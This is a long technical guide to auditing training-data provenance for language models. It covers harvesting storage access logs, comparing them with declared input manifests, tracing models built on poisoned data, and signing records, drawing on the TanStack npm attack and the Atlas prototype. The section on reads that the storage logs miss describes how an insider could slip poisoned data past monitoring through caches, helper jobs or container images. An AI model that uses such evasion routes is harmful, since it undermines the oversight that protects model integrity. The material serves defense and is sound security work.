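The number of log entries depends on how the training program reads its data. If the example run reads each 1 GiB shard in pieces of 8 MiB, the total is:

12,000 shards × 128 reads × 2 passes = 3,072,000 entries

The 20 support files add a negligible number of log entries. AWS's sample entry is about 1,100 characters long, so 1 KB per entry is a fair estimate. At that size, the run produces about 3 GB of logs.

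CloudTrail charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, or $3.07 for the run, plus storage. S3 delivers server access logs to a bucket for free, and storing 3 GB should cost only cents a month. Google Cloud charges for logs by volume beyond a free allotment. Yelp shrank its logs by 85% by converting them to a compressed table format, and the same reduction would bring the 3 GB here to less than 0.5 GB.

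Smaller reads produce far more entries:

| Size of each read | Entries | Log volume at 1 KB each | CloudTrail charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GiB (a whole shard) | 24,000 | 24 MB | $0.02 |
| 8 MiB | 3,072,000 | 3.1 GB | $3.07 |
| 128 KiB | 196,608,000 | 197 GB | $197 |
| 4 KiB (one example) | 6.3 billion | 6.3 TB | $6,291 |

Even the logging cost in the last row is less than 0.1% of the cost of a $10 million run. Logging adds far less to the cost of a run than some forms of isolation, which slow it by 5% or more.

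The bill can be much larger if the rest of the company uses the same buckets. Yelp generates terabytes of S3 logs every day. At 1 KB per entry, each terabyte covers a billion requests, which CloudTrail would charge $1,000 to record. Yelp chose server access logs because of this cost. Limiting a training account to a few buckets therefore makes it cheaper to monitor as well as safer.

Engineers' time will probably cost more than the logs. Yelp spent most of its effort on making the daily processing reliable enough to run without manual work. Its queries failed regularly when the shared database service was overloaded, and the jobs had to retry them without losing or repeating entries.

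### Systems that have rebuilt lineage from logs

Companies have long used logs to work out which data came from which, a relationship that data engineers call lineage. In 2016, Google described Goods, a catalog of its internal datasets that examined production logs after jobs had finished to find out what they had read and written, so teams did not have to declare anything. There were so many access events that Google processed only a sample of them, and it traced the connections between datasets for only a few steps. Sampling is reasonable for a catalog, since a dataset in regular use will soon turn up in the sample, but it would miss most single undeclared reads.

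Microsoft's OneProvenance extracts lineage from database event logs, and its main published result is that it is faster than earlier methods. In 2025 Meta described a system that combines analysis of its code with observations of running programs. Part of the system compares the data entering and leaving a program, which can reveal connections that are unclear from the code alone. Meta uses the results to enforce privacy rules.

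Darshan, a tool widely used in scientific computing, records how much data each job reads from each file, mainly to diagnose slow programs. It is more like explicit logging than collecting the storage system's logs, because it runs as a library inside the job and the tenant can switch it off.

*LINEAGEX* (2025) traces how each column of a table depends on columns in other tables, using only the text of database queries. This helps when privacy rules keep an engineer out of the database itself. Yelp (2026) instead uses S3 logs to add up the use of each of its tables. It also expects people who read old data from cold storage to acknowledge the cost, so that the analysis justifies it.

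PredTrace, described in *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024), is the only one of these newer systems with a clear error rate. It finds the input rows behind a given row of a query result. It starts with a condition that picks out the result row and works backward through the query to a condition that picks out the input rows. The answer is exact if the system has saved the intermediate results. With only the query log, PredTrace may also return rows that contributed nothing, and its average false-positive rate was as low as 6.6%. The tests covered a standard set of database queries and 70 data-processing programs from public notebooks.

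For security, a list with some extra rows is better than one with gaps, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but can't investigate a read the list omits. The 6.6% figure doesn't apply to training, though, because a database query specifies exactly which rows it uses, while a storage log shows only that a program fetched part of a file. The training code may have discarded the data or used it a hundred times.

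These systems were built for governance, privacy, cost control, debugging or performance, not to catch an attacker. Their published results include no test in which someone tried to hide a read, and no error rate for matching storage reads to the dataset versions in a training run.

An organization can measure part of that error itself. Engineers can run a test job that reads a known set of objects from every store, then count how many the harvesting program finds. If it finds all of them, a standard approximation gives an upper limit for the true miss rate, with 95% confidence:

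highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / number of test reads

If 3,000 test reads produce no misses, the miss rate is probably below 0.1%. The test should include copied objects, requests without a version ID and names with unusual characters, because matching is most likely to fail in these cases. Engineers should also repeat the test when the log format changes, since AWS occasionally adds new fields.

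## Compare the logs with the declared inputs

The input manifest lists what a run may read, and the harvested logs record what it did read. If the access restrictions worked perfectly, the logs would match the manifest. They often won't, because access settings are, according to SLSA, "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

### The comparison

An object version is one state of a stored file, identified by its bucket, name and version ID. Let D be the set of object versions that the manifest declares, and R the set that the run read according to the logs. R − D means everything in R that is not in D.

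```
undeclared = R − D      (read but not declared)
unread     = D − R      (declared but not read)

for each object version v in both R and D:
    passes(v) = bytes sent for v ÷ size of v
    flag v if passes(v) differs from the planned number
```

Programmers check ordinary software builds in much the same way. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) describes EChecker, a tool that traces which files a build opens and compares them with the build's instructions. A file that the build uses but does not declare is a missing dependency, and one that it declares but never uses is redundant. *LaForge* (2021) cites a study in which more than two-thirds of the open-source programs examined had serious errors in their build instructions. Training jobs probably have at least as many errors, so most of the undeclared reads a company finds when it starts making this comparison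 will probably be honest mistakes.

### Results for the example run

The manifest of the example run declares 12,020 object versions, and the logs show that it read 12,031. The net difference is only 11, but the comparison finds 14 undeclared reads and 3 unread objects:

12,020 − 3 + 14 = 12,031

Ten of the 14 are checkpoint files that the run saved and then loaded after a restart, so nobody could have listed their digests in advance. The reviewer should confirm from the write logs that the run's own account created each file, and that the file's digest was the same when loaded as when saved. Exempting the whole checkpoint folder from the comparison would hide forum posts that another job had copied into it. EChecker ignores files outside the project on the basis of their paths, which is reasonable when looking for mistakes but not when looking for tampering.

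Three more are newer versions of approved shards, which also explains the three unread objects. The data loader requested the latest version of each shard, so it read the replacements instead of the approved versions. Locking the approved versions had not prevented anyone from uploading newer ones under the same names. The replacements must have been uploaded before the run first reached those shards. If they had been uploaded between the two passes, the logs would show both versions.

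The reviewer needs to find out who uploaded the new versions and what they changed. Three shards are only 0.025% of the dataset, but at 4 KiB per example they hold about 786,000 examples, far more than the 250 documents that can create a simple backdoor. If the change was harmless, such as a formatting fix, the person who approves data can accept the new versions, and the provenance record should list them in place of the old ones. Otherwise, the engineers must return to a checkpoint from before the run read any of the three shards. Either way, they should fix the loader so that it always requests a specific version.

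A program that compared only names would miss the replacements entirely. It would report 11 undeclared objects and none unread.

The last undeclared file came from an engineer's personal storage bucket. It is the most worrying of the 14, though it may have an innocent explanation. The bucket's owner could delete the file, so the security team should first save a copy of the exact version that the run read. They can then ask the person who launched the run about the file and check the training code to see what it did with it. They also need to find out how the run's account got access to the bucket.

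Until the engineers know more, they should assume the model trained on the file. Deleting it now would not remove its effect on the weights. Unless a reviewer approves the file, the engineers must return to a checkpoint saved before the file was read and retrain from there.

The byte check has to cover each object separately. The run should have read 24,000 GiB in two passes, and the dataset's total will still match that figure if the three replacement shards are the same size as the originals.

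This check is better at finding shards that the run read too often. Reading a shard ten times instead of twice would give its contents five times the planned weight, which an attacker could use to strengthen poison already in it. Restarts also cause extra reads. If the example run lasts 30 days, it reads about 33 GiB an hour, so repeating an hour of training after a failure would add about 33 GiB. Engineers can check whether the extra reads match the times of the restarts.

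### What an unread object means

Yelp uses a similar subtraction to find data it can delete. It takes S3's inventory of stored objects and removes from that list those that appear in the access logs. S3 may lose some log entries, but Yelp accepts this because it judges whole folders at a time and waits much longer than the longest log delay it has seen.

In the example run, lost log entries could hide the read of a small support file but are unlikely to hide the read of a whole shard. The reviewer should therefore wait for late logs before concluding that the run never read a support file. Even if the late logs show no read, the run may have obtained the data from somewhere else, such as a cache. If the logs show no read of an object that the model clearly needed, such as the tokenizer, that suggests they don't cover everything the run could read.

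### Reads that the storage logs miss

The comparison is good at catching mistakes. An insider who writes the training script and knows about the comparison has several ways around it.

Caches may be the easiest way to keep a read out of the logs. Many training jobs use a program that makes a storage bucket look like an ordinary folder and can keep copies of files on the machine. According to Google Cloud's *gcsfuse file cache*, reading a cached file sends no request to the storage service until the cache entry expires. Entries expire after 60 seconds by default, but a customer can remove the limit. Copies may remain on the disk after a restart, and any program with access to the cache folder can open them. An insider could therefore fetch the forum posts in one job and train on them in a later job on the same machine, and the logs would show only the first job's read.

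Caching also makes the byte check less reliable. If the second pass comes from the cache, the logs show bytes for only one pass. When a program reads the beginning of a file, Google Cloud's cache also downloads the rest, so the logs may show a full pass over a shard that the job barely used.

AWS's *Configuring and using Mountpoint* describes a similar program with an optional shared cache, which copies objects of up to 1 MB into a second bucket and never deletes the copies. Anyone with access to that bucket can read them, and the company will see those reads only if it also logs the second bucket.

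A company can close much of this gap by clearing the disks before each run and logging every cache bucket. It can also record which files the operating system opens. *Bomfather* (Srinivasan, Naveen and Naveen, 2025) describes a tool that does this for software builds using eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. The tool records and hashes every file that a build opens, including local files that never appear in storage logs. In a test on a build of the Go compiler that declared five dependencies, it recorded 185,184 file accesses.

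A reviewer would need to filter out thousands of harmless system files to find one bad read in a list like that. Srinivasan and colleagues do not report how much the monitoring slows a job. According to *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020), a Linux tracer that replaces a standard software library misses programs that contact the kernel directly. Kernel monitoring avoids that weakness, but a tenant with administrator rights could switch it off. Because kernel monitoring follows files, it would also miss data that arrives over the network and stays in memory.

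The insider could also start a second job under a separate account to read the forum posts and send them to the training machines. The posts would then never appear among the run's own reads. The company can block this with network rules that let the training machines contact only one another and approved services.

If a run uses a helper service, for example to prepare batches of data, the service's reads should count as part of the run. Meta's *Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (2025) describes a way to link those reads to the run. Meta logs each write with the same key as the reads behind it, even when the work is spread over several machines. The logging depends on a library built into Meta's data systems, so a program that avoids the library could probably pass data along unrecorded.

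Data inside the training code or container image is harder to find. The storage logs show at most that the machine downloaded the image. Kernel monitoring would reveal a script that opened an unexpected data file in the image, but would not distinguish training examples written into the source code from the rest of the program. Reviewing the code and building images from reviewed sources both help, but 2 MB of poisoned text could be easy to overlook among thousands of package files.

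*AIBoMGen* avoids this problem by banning custom code. Users upload data and a model and choose settings for an approved training program. According to the paper, users who could run arbitrary code could falsify the record. But the platform is a proof of concept and supports only certain TensorFlow jobs, which sort data into categories or predict numbers. Developers of large models usually need to write their own training code, so few could accept the ban on custom code today.

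Files that the run downloads directly from the web do not appear in the storage logs either. If all downloads must pass through a recording proxy, the program can add the proxy's entries to R and compare them with the manifest. An attacker could still hide data inside a permitted download, such as a software package.

### Reads that look legitimate

If several runs share an account, a reviewer may attribute an undeclared read to the wrong run. Giving each run its own account mostly solves this, but an insider might still use a colleague's credentials. The reviewer should therefore also search the logs by machine. AWS provides a query that counts how many identities used each network address. For a machine reserved for one run, the logs should normally show only that run's account and the platform's own services. The search is less useful if many machines share one outgoing address.

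An insider might also copy the forum posts into the approved dataset's folder and name the copy "shard-12001". Comparing folder names would not reveal the copy, but comparing exact versions would. But if the insider adds the copy before the manifest is final, the approver may accept it along with everything else.

To prevent this, the approver can check who created each new object and whether its digest matches any data that the company has rejected. But changing a single character defeats the digest check. The matching method in Meta (2025) tolerates some changes because it treats a connection as highly likely if a program's input and output are identical or one contains the other. In Meta's example, the method fails to match a list of religions with an output that only counts them. It would probably also miss paraphrased or translated forum posts.

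The comparison cannot find poison in data that reviewers have approved, because the logged inputs match the declared ones. *AIBoMGen* also does not detect a poisoned dataset if its format is valid. Screening the data and testing the model can catch some poison, but both may miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Checking during or after the run

A comparison after the run is more complete. Late log entries have had time to arrive, and reviewers can tell which declared objects the run never read only once it has finished. But by then the company has already paid for the training. Suppose a 30-day run that costs $10 million reads an undeclared file at the end of day 3. If a reviewer finds and rejects the file only after the run, the company has to repeat 27 days of training, which costs $9 million.

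A live comparison checks each new log entry against the manifest during training and sends an alert when it finds an undeclared read. CloudTrail entries usually arrive five minutes after the read, so if an engineer stops the job half an hour after that, the loss is limited to 35 minutes of training, or about $8,000. Restarting from a checkpoint saved up to an hour before the read could add up to another $14,000.

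Small delays can still cause errors. AWS warns that an entry from just before midnight may end up in the next day's folder, so the program should search both days.

Stopping the job automatically would be faster, but if one false alarm a day wasted an hour, it would add more than $400,000 to the cost of the run. It makes more sense to stop the job automatically only when it reads from somewhere no training run should use, such as a personal bucket, and to have a person review the other alerts. During the review, the platform must keep the last checkpoint from before the suspicious read, because many jobs delete old checkpoints to save space.

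Some checks can happen before training. Meta starts a training job only if it permits all of the job's data to be used for that purpose, and then monitors for new or changed data flows. Chaudhuri and colleagues also want automatic policies to detect bad datasets before the company pays for training and testing.

A final comparison is still necessary after a live one, because the program may miss an entry that arrives days late and cannot judge the number of passes until the run ends. The company should hold back the model until the final comparison, ideally about ten days after the run. For a $2,000 fine-tuning job, the final comparison alone may be enough, because repeating the job is cheap.

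### Measure coverage with planted reads

Engineers can test both the harvesting program and the reviewers by having test jobs open harmless files that are not in the manifest, then counting how many of these planted reads lead to an investigation. A planted read counts as missed if the program finds it but a reviewer dismisses the alert. Reviewers should not know when to expect planted reads, and the test jobs should discard the files' contents so that nothing reaches a model.

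The approximation 3 / n for the highest plausible miss rate is rough when the test is small. If the reviewers detect all n plants, the exact limit with 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true miss rate were higher than this, reviewers would have less than a 5% chance of detecting every plant. The table also shows the result if reviewers miss one plant.

| Planted reads | Highest plausible miss rate, all detected | Highest plausible miss rate, one missed |
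|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Ten successful detections are therefore weak evidence. To claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the company must detect all of 299 plants. For 99% confidence, it must detect all of 459.

These figures apply only to reads that resemble the plants. Planting 300 reads from an ordinary unlisted bucket doesn't test whether reviewers would detect reads of cached files or data from a helper job. If engineers divide 300 plants equally among ten routes and reviewers detect them all, the miss rate for any one route could still be as high as 9.5%. An attacker who knows the system will choose the weakest route, so the highest miss rate among the routes matters more than the average.

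The formula also assumes that one miss does not make another more likely. This fails if someone forgets to turn on logging for a bucket, because every read from that bucket then goes unrecorded. Engineers should spread the plants across many buckets, machines and days to find such failures. They should also record how long each alert takes, because the measured times give a better estimate of the money at risk than the advertised log delay.

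Meta says that measuring the coverage of its data-tracking system helped improve it, but gives no figures. Without results from a test like this, a company that finds no undeclared reads can't say how likely it would have been to detect one.

### Find every model that used bad data

The harvested lists remain useful after a run because people may discover a problem with a dataset years later. A Stanford investigation, cited by *AIBoMGen*, found many images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a large public image dataset. After a discovery like that, a company needs to know which of its models used the data, directly or indirectly.

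The search follows the data from run to run:

```
affected = {bad dataset version}

repeat:
    find every run that read anything in affected
    add the outputs of those runs to affected
until a round adds nothing new
```

The runs must include data preparation as well as training, since a cleaned copy of a bad dataset may still contain the problem. Suppose someone finds poison in one of the three replacement shards from the example run. The first round of the search finds the large model. The second finds two models fine-tuned from it, and the third finds a compressed phone version of one of those two. Four models are affected, although only the large model's training run read the shard.

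The search should use R instead of D. The manifest for the large model lists the approved versions of the three shards, so a search of manifests would not connect the model to the poisoned replacement. If the approved version were the bad one, the same search would flag a run that never read it.

Such searches are possible at a very large scale. Jha and Aydin's *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* describes a system at Meta that tracks billions of connections among AI, data-warehouse and web systems. To keep the results manageable, Meta's developers can exclude a branch, along with everything downstream of it, once they decide that it no longer contains the data they are tracing. This suits a search for personal information, but a security team should exclude branches more cautiously because removing names from a text, for example, may leave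 a backdoor trigger intact.

Smaller organizations can consider other tools. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes linked, signed records that trace known software flaws through training data, code and models. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend GUAC, an open-source program that collects supply-chain records and lets users query them. *AIBoMGen* produces a record for each training job but does not yet link the records automatically.

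A search can also start from a stolen account. Yelp uses its S3 logs to find which buckets a compromised account accessed. A company could look for the files the account wrote, treat them as potentially bad, and trace every model that used them.

This comparison depends on keeping the records long enough. AWS's suggested settings move logs to slow archive storage after 180 days, with optional deletion after seven years. The harvested list for the example run would be a few megabytes at most, compared with about 3 GB for the raw logs, so the company can keep it for as long as anyone uses the model or models derived from it.

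Training on bad data does not always change a model's behavior noticeably, so a model on the resulting list may be harmless. The company still has to decide whether to test, retrain or withdraw each one. It also has to warn outside organizations that received an affected model, since any models they built from it will not appear in the company's records.

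## Protect the record until it is signed

An attacker who can use the platform's signing identity can defeat the protection gained by harvesting and comparing logs. In May 2026, attackers gained such an identity from TanStack, a family of open-source web libraries.

### How the TanStack attackers got valid attestations

On May 11, 2026, attackers took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, a public registry for JavaScript code, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). Each version tried to steal access keys from whoever installed it.

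The project built its releases on GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripted jobs on hosted machines. A stranger's proposed code change started a job that, because of a misconfiguration, ran with the project's own trust. That job put malicious files in a cache that the release job also used. When maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release job loaded those files, and the malicious code took an identity token from the machine's memory. The token, which identifies the job to other services, let the attackers publish and sign as TanStack without stealing a permanent key or editing the release script.

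A training platform has the same weakness if experimental jobs and release runs share a writable cache and the machines in a release run can request a signature themselves.

The security company StepSecurity detected the attack. Its researcher Kurmi (2026) wrote that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, and press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated the claim, so the attack seemed to have defeated the standard's highest build level.

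SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but the platform met only Level 2, the most that npm's built-in provenance offers. The platform had let one job poison another's cache, let malicious code persist from one job to the next, and given the job access to the signing identity, all of which Level 3 forbids.

The maintainers have an interest in defending their standard, but its written requirements support their position. StepSecurity's broader point still stands, that provenance shows which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline behaved as intended. SLSA's maintainers concede that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted platform can still obtain a record that passes. The dispute also shows that an attestation can identify a platform without proving the platform's level, which someone has to assess separately.

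Similar attacks followed. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

A September attack would probably have succeeded even on a Level 3 platform. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that someone used a maintainer's account to push malicious code to a project's main branch and changed the release script to publish it unattended. The attestation accurately recorded the attacker's commit. Isolation can't help when the approved source is malicious, so a verifier also needs evidence that someone reviewed the code.

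### An alarm that was missing

Both TanStack release jobs ended with the status "failure". The malicious code had broken the project's tests, so the official publishing step never ran, according to Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026). The packages appeared on npm anyway, so a program comparing GitHub's job history with the npm registry could have detected the mismatch and raised an alarm.

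SLSA's maintainers say such an alert would have exposed the attack within minutes. The first job ended at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its packages appeared, and the second batch appeared at 19:26:14. An alert that automatically blocked publishing would have had nearly five and a half minutes to stop the second batch, but would have been too late for the first.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own systems had raised no alert. The project acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not broken the tests.

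This kind of alarm is more useful in training, because a company can hold back a finished model while late log entries arrive. Every signature must correspond to a run that ended successfully, and the platform itself must have started the signing step. A more careful attacker would leave the tests intact, so the company can't rely on the run's status alone.

### Separate the job, the log and the key

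The TanStack attack succeeded because the job that ran untrusted code could also use the signing identity. A training platform should divide these powers so that no single account can both cause a false record and hide the evidence:

| Who | Training code and settings | Provenance record | Signing key | Stored logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant and training job | Can change | Can supply marked, unverified fields | No access | No access |
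| Control plane | Can read | Writes | Can request a signature | Can read |
| Signing service | No access | Can read | Uses | Can read the result of the comparison |
| Log team | No access | No access | No access | Manages, but cannot edit or delete early |

**The control plane writes the record.** It already tracks the manifest, the container image, the machines and the times, and it can take the list of reads from the harvested logs. It is safer for the control plane to also compute the digest of the final weights, after ending the job's write access to them, although SLSA lets the job supply the digest of its own output.

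**The job cannot reach the key.** Many projects now sign with Sigstore, a set of free tools and public services that replaces permanent keys with short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training workflow proves its identity with a token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and certificate, so a company can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

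Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key, but they would not have stopped the TanStack attackers, who needed their token for only a few minutes. If the training workflow can request a certificate, malicious code inside it may be able to request one too. The identity should therefore belong to a separate signing service, which should not sign if the run failed, nobody approved the manifest, or the final comparison still contains an unresolved read.

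A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), blamed npm settings that trusted TanStack's whole repository instead of one script on one protected branch. Narrower settings are sensible, but they may not have been enough here because, according to SLSA, the malicious code was running inside the correct release script on the main branch.

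Separating the key also moves trust to whoever maintains the separate system. GitHub's route to Level 3 requires developers to call a shared release script instead of writing their own, and SLSA's maintainers point out that this shifts trust to whoever controls that script. Changes to the control plane and signing service therefore need a second person's approval and an automatic alert. In the September attack, the change that made every push start the release script came 14 minutes before the script could publish unattended, so an alert might have arrived in time.

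The storage service should deliver the logs straight to a separate account that neither the tenant nor the training team can write to, with a lock that prevents anyone from deleting them for a fixed period. The job history and the table that links storage locations to dataset names need the same protection.

### Make changes to the log visible

Access controls fail if an administrator of the log store is dishonest or loses an account to an attacker. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. The log collector combines each new entry with the digest of everything before it:

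hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the digest after entry i, and H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining. If someone changes entry 500, h₅₀₀ and every later digest change.

An administrator who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute all the later digests. The collector therefore has to regularly send the newest digest somewhere the administrator doesn't control, such as another company's storage or a public log. The outside copy also shows whether someone has cut off the end of the log.

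Checking one old entry in a simple chain means recomputing every digest after it. An append-only Merkle tree, which can grow but whose existing entries never change, makes this much faster. A proof that one of the example run's 3,072,000 entries belongs to the tree needs only 22 digests, or 704 bytes. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's.

Public signing logs use this structure. Google says Sigstore's log rules out split-view attacks, so every user gets the same model. This guarantee holds only if everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

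#### The interval before an entry is committed

An entry is protected only after a digest covering it has been copied outside the log store. If the example run lasts 30 days, it produces about 4,270 entries an hour. With hourly copies, an intruder in the log store could change up to that many entries without causing a mismatch. Copying the digest every minute would reduce the number to about 71.

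Frequent copies take very little storage or computation. One root a minute for 30 days makes 43,200 roots, or 1.4 MB. Hashing the run's 3 GB of log entries would take one processor core a few seconds in total, at the 1 GiB per second assumed for the shards.

Entries also take time to be delivered. During that delay, CloudTrail's entries are inside AWS's systems, out of the training team's reach. Logs from the training machines are more exposed, because a data loader or kernel monitor may hold new entries in memory on a machine that the attacker already controls. It should therefore forward them immediately.

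Someone can turn logging off without altering any existing entry. To make this detectable, the collector can number its entries and write one every minute, even when nothing happens. A missing number or a minute without an entry is then a reason to investigate.

Neither a chain nor a tree can show that an entry was true when it arrived. If the tenant's code writes a false entry, the log will preserve it unchanged. Hashing therefore works best for logs the tenant cannot write to, such as the storage system's own logs and the control plane's job history.

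### Sign a long run in segments

If the platform signs only the final model, the records of a 30-day run remain unsigned for up to 30 days. The platform can instead sign a record each time the run saves a checkpoint. Each record contains the digest of the one before it, so the records form a chain. For the example run, with invented and shortened digests, one of them might look like this:

```
run                    large-model-november
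segment                212
previous record        sha256: e07c...4b19

starting checkpoint    sha256: 31fa...c082
restarted              yes, after hardware failure
input manifest         sha256: 7d95...aa10
logged reads           sha256: 0c6e...d3f7
log root               sha256: b248...61ec
ending checkpoint      sha256: 95d1...2e70
```

The starting checkpoint must match the ending checkpoint of segment 211. The platform has to check this before the job loads the checkpoint, or the company will pay for training on top of corrupted weights.

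Storage log entries may arrive after the platform has signed a segment, so each record's list of reads is provisional. The final record can add the late entries and the result of the full comparison without changing earlier records.

Failures create branches in the chain. If a machine breaks halfway through segment 212 and the job returns to the checkpoint from segment 211, the platform should keep a record of the failed attempt and mark it abandoned. It should do the same when engineers return to an earlier checkpoint because of an undeclared read. If someone later uses a checkpoint from an abandoned branch, the starting digest in the next record will show it.

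The chain also limits the damage from a stolen signing key. If the company learns that someone stole the key on day 20, it can still rely on the records for the first 19 days, provided it has outside copies of their digests made before the theft.

#### The cost of signing checkpoints

Checkpoint signing was off by default in Google's library in 2024 because of the delay it adds. Most of that delay comes from computing the digest of a large file, and signing the digest takes almost no time.

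Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters, and each needs 14 bytes for the weight and the extra numbers that the training method keeps with it. One checkpoint is then 560 GB. If the example run saves one every hour for 30 days, it saves 720 of them. The table uses the earlier hashing speed and assumes that the whole run costs $10 million:

| How the platform hashes checkpoints | Delay per checkpoint | Delay over the run | Cost |
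|---|---|---|---|
| One core, while training waits | 8.7 minutes | 4.3 days | About $1.5 million |
| 64 cores, while training waits | 8 seconds | 1.6 hours | About $23,000 |
| In the background, while training continues | Close to zero | Close to zero | Mainly processor time and storage reads |

The default made sense for a library that might run on a single machine. On a large cluster, each host can hash the part of the checkpoint it saves, so the delay is not a good reason to leave checkpoints unsigned.

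Hashing in the background leaves a short gap between the save and the platform's read, when someone could replace the file. The job can close this gap by hashing the data in memory as it saves, but that digest comes from the tenant's code. It is safest to compute both digests and investigate if they differ.

### Model signing in 2026

Model signing has moved from an experiment to regular use at some large companies, but mostly for finished models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uploads it, deploys it or builds on it, but does not mention checkpoints. The library it announces works with Sigstore, ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates.

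*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented a common format for these signatures. NVIDIA has used it for all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Coalition for Secure AI's guide *signing ml artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for organizations that adopt signing.

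OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically during upload. Authors don't have to change how they work, but if someone replaces the weights after training and before upload, the site will sign the replacement.

Google called version 1.0 of the software stable, but the package listing for a later version, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), classifies it as alpha.

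Signed records of the training inputs are less developed. In 2025, dataset signatures and tamper-proof metadata were still future goals for the project. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and Maruseac, 2025) explored how model publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets. Because model signing doesn't cover a compromised training process, a company still needs to keep the job, log and key separate.

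### Atlas: trusted hardware with a public log

In *Atlas*, Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) present a prototype that combines many of these protections. They address the case where one company trains a model on another's machines and later has to convince a third party that nobody tampered with the model. They treat the machine operator, the model-sharing site and even the model's producer as possible attackers.

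Atlas runs each training or data-preparation step in a confidential virtual machine, using an Intel technology called TDX. A program called the attestation client monitors the step from a neighboring container. The process has four stages:

1. The client hashes every artifact that enters or leaves the step, and asks a verification service to check the inputs.
2. It checks the hardware's report on the software environment before the step begins, and tracks changes to the data, settings and weights while it runs.
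3. At the end, it writes a record and signs it with a key generated inside the protected environment. The record includes the digest of the attestation for each input that passed verification, which links the steps into a chain.
4. It submits the record to an append-only log based on Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The log accepts a record only if its signature and hardware measurements are valid.

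The hardware makes it difficult for the operator to interfere while the step is running, and the log exposes changes made afterward. A log alone would preserve a false record from a compromised machine, and hardware alone would not stop an operator from discarding an inconvenient record and showing only the others.

To verify a model, Atlas checks the signatures and compares each artifact with a known-good digest. It then examines the hardware evidence of how the step ran, and traces the records back through earlier steps as far as the verifier's policy requires.

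#### The two case studies

The researchers connected Atlas to Kubeflow, a common system for managing training jobs, and tested it on two fine-tuning tasks. The first task used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. The second task, run on Intel Xeon processors, used BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. This task started from two base models of about 2 billion parameters each and trained on search queries paired with good and bad matches.

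Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all the tests, mainly from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, but caching earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and don't report how long the runs took or how often the client wrote a record, so the 8% overhead can't be applied to a 30-day run. If most of the overhead comes from writing a record for each artifact, it could be lower for a long run with few checkpoints. It could also be higher for a run on many hosts, and the researchers leave training across several protected machines to future work.

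#### What Atlas asks users to trust

Atlas assumes that the processor and the cryptography work correctly, that participants manage their keys well, and that the people who run the log and the verification service are honest. It does not defend against physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

Some gaps come from the prototype. Its protected environment covers the CPU but not the GPU, where most training of large models happens. The researchers did not test Atlas with the protected mode of newer GPUs. The client also keeps records in a local cache before sending them to the log, so a crash or an attack before then could erase them. For convenience, the researchers put the verifier in the same container as the client. A company that distrusts the operator should run the verifier somewhere else.

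Atlas is least convincing on files that a script reads without declaring them. It argues that its complete record of operations makes hidden dependencies detectable, but it reports no test with a script written to hide one. The client gets its information about artifacts largely from Kubeflow, so it could probably miss a file that the training code opens without reporting it to Kubeflow. Independent storage logs would help, and the control plane could add their digest to the signed record.

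### What to check before accepting a model

A verifier is the person or program that decides whether a model may enter a trusted environment, for example to go into a product or serve as a base model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a verifier using Sigstore confirms that the signature matches the signer's certificate and appears in the public log. These two checks are not enough, because the TanStack packages would have passed both.

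The table lists the checks for a training run and shows how each kind of check would have worked in the two npm attacks. "GHAPPIER" is the malware in the September attack.

| Check | What to compare | TanStack | GHAPPIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Digest of the weights with the digest in the record | Pass | Pass |
| Signature | Signer with the expected platform; entry in the public log | Pass | Pass |
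| Platform | Its separately assessed level with the level the policy requires | Fail if the policy requires Level 3 | Fail if the policy requires Level 3 |
| Run | Signature with a successful run in the job history | Fail | Not reported |
| Code | Commit and settings with those that a second person approved | Pass | Fail |
| Inputs | Final log comparison with the approved manifest, including caches | Fail | Pass |
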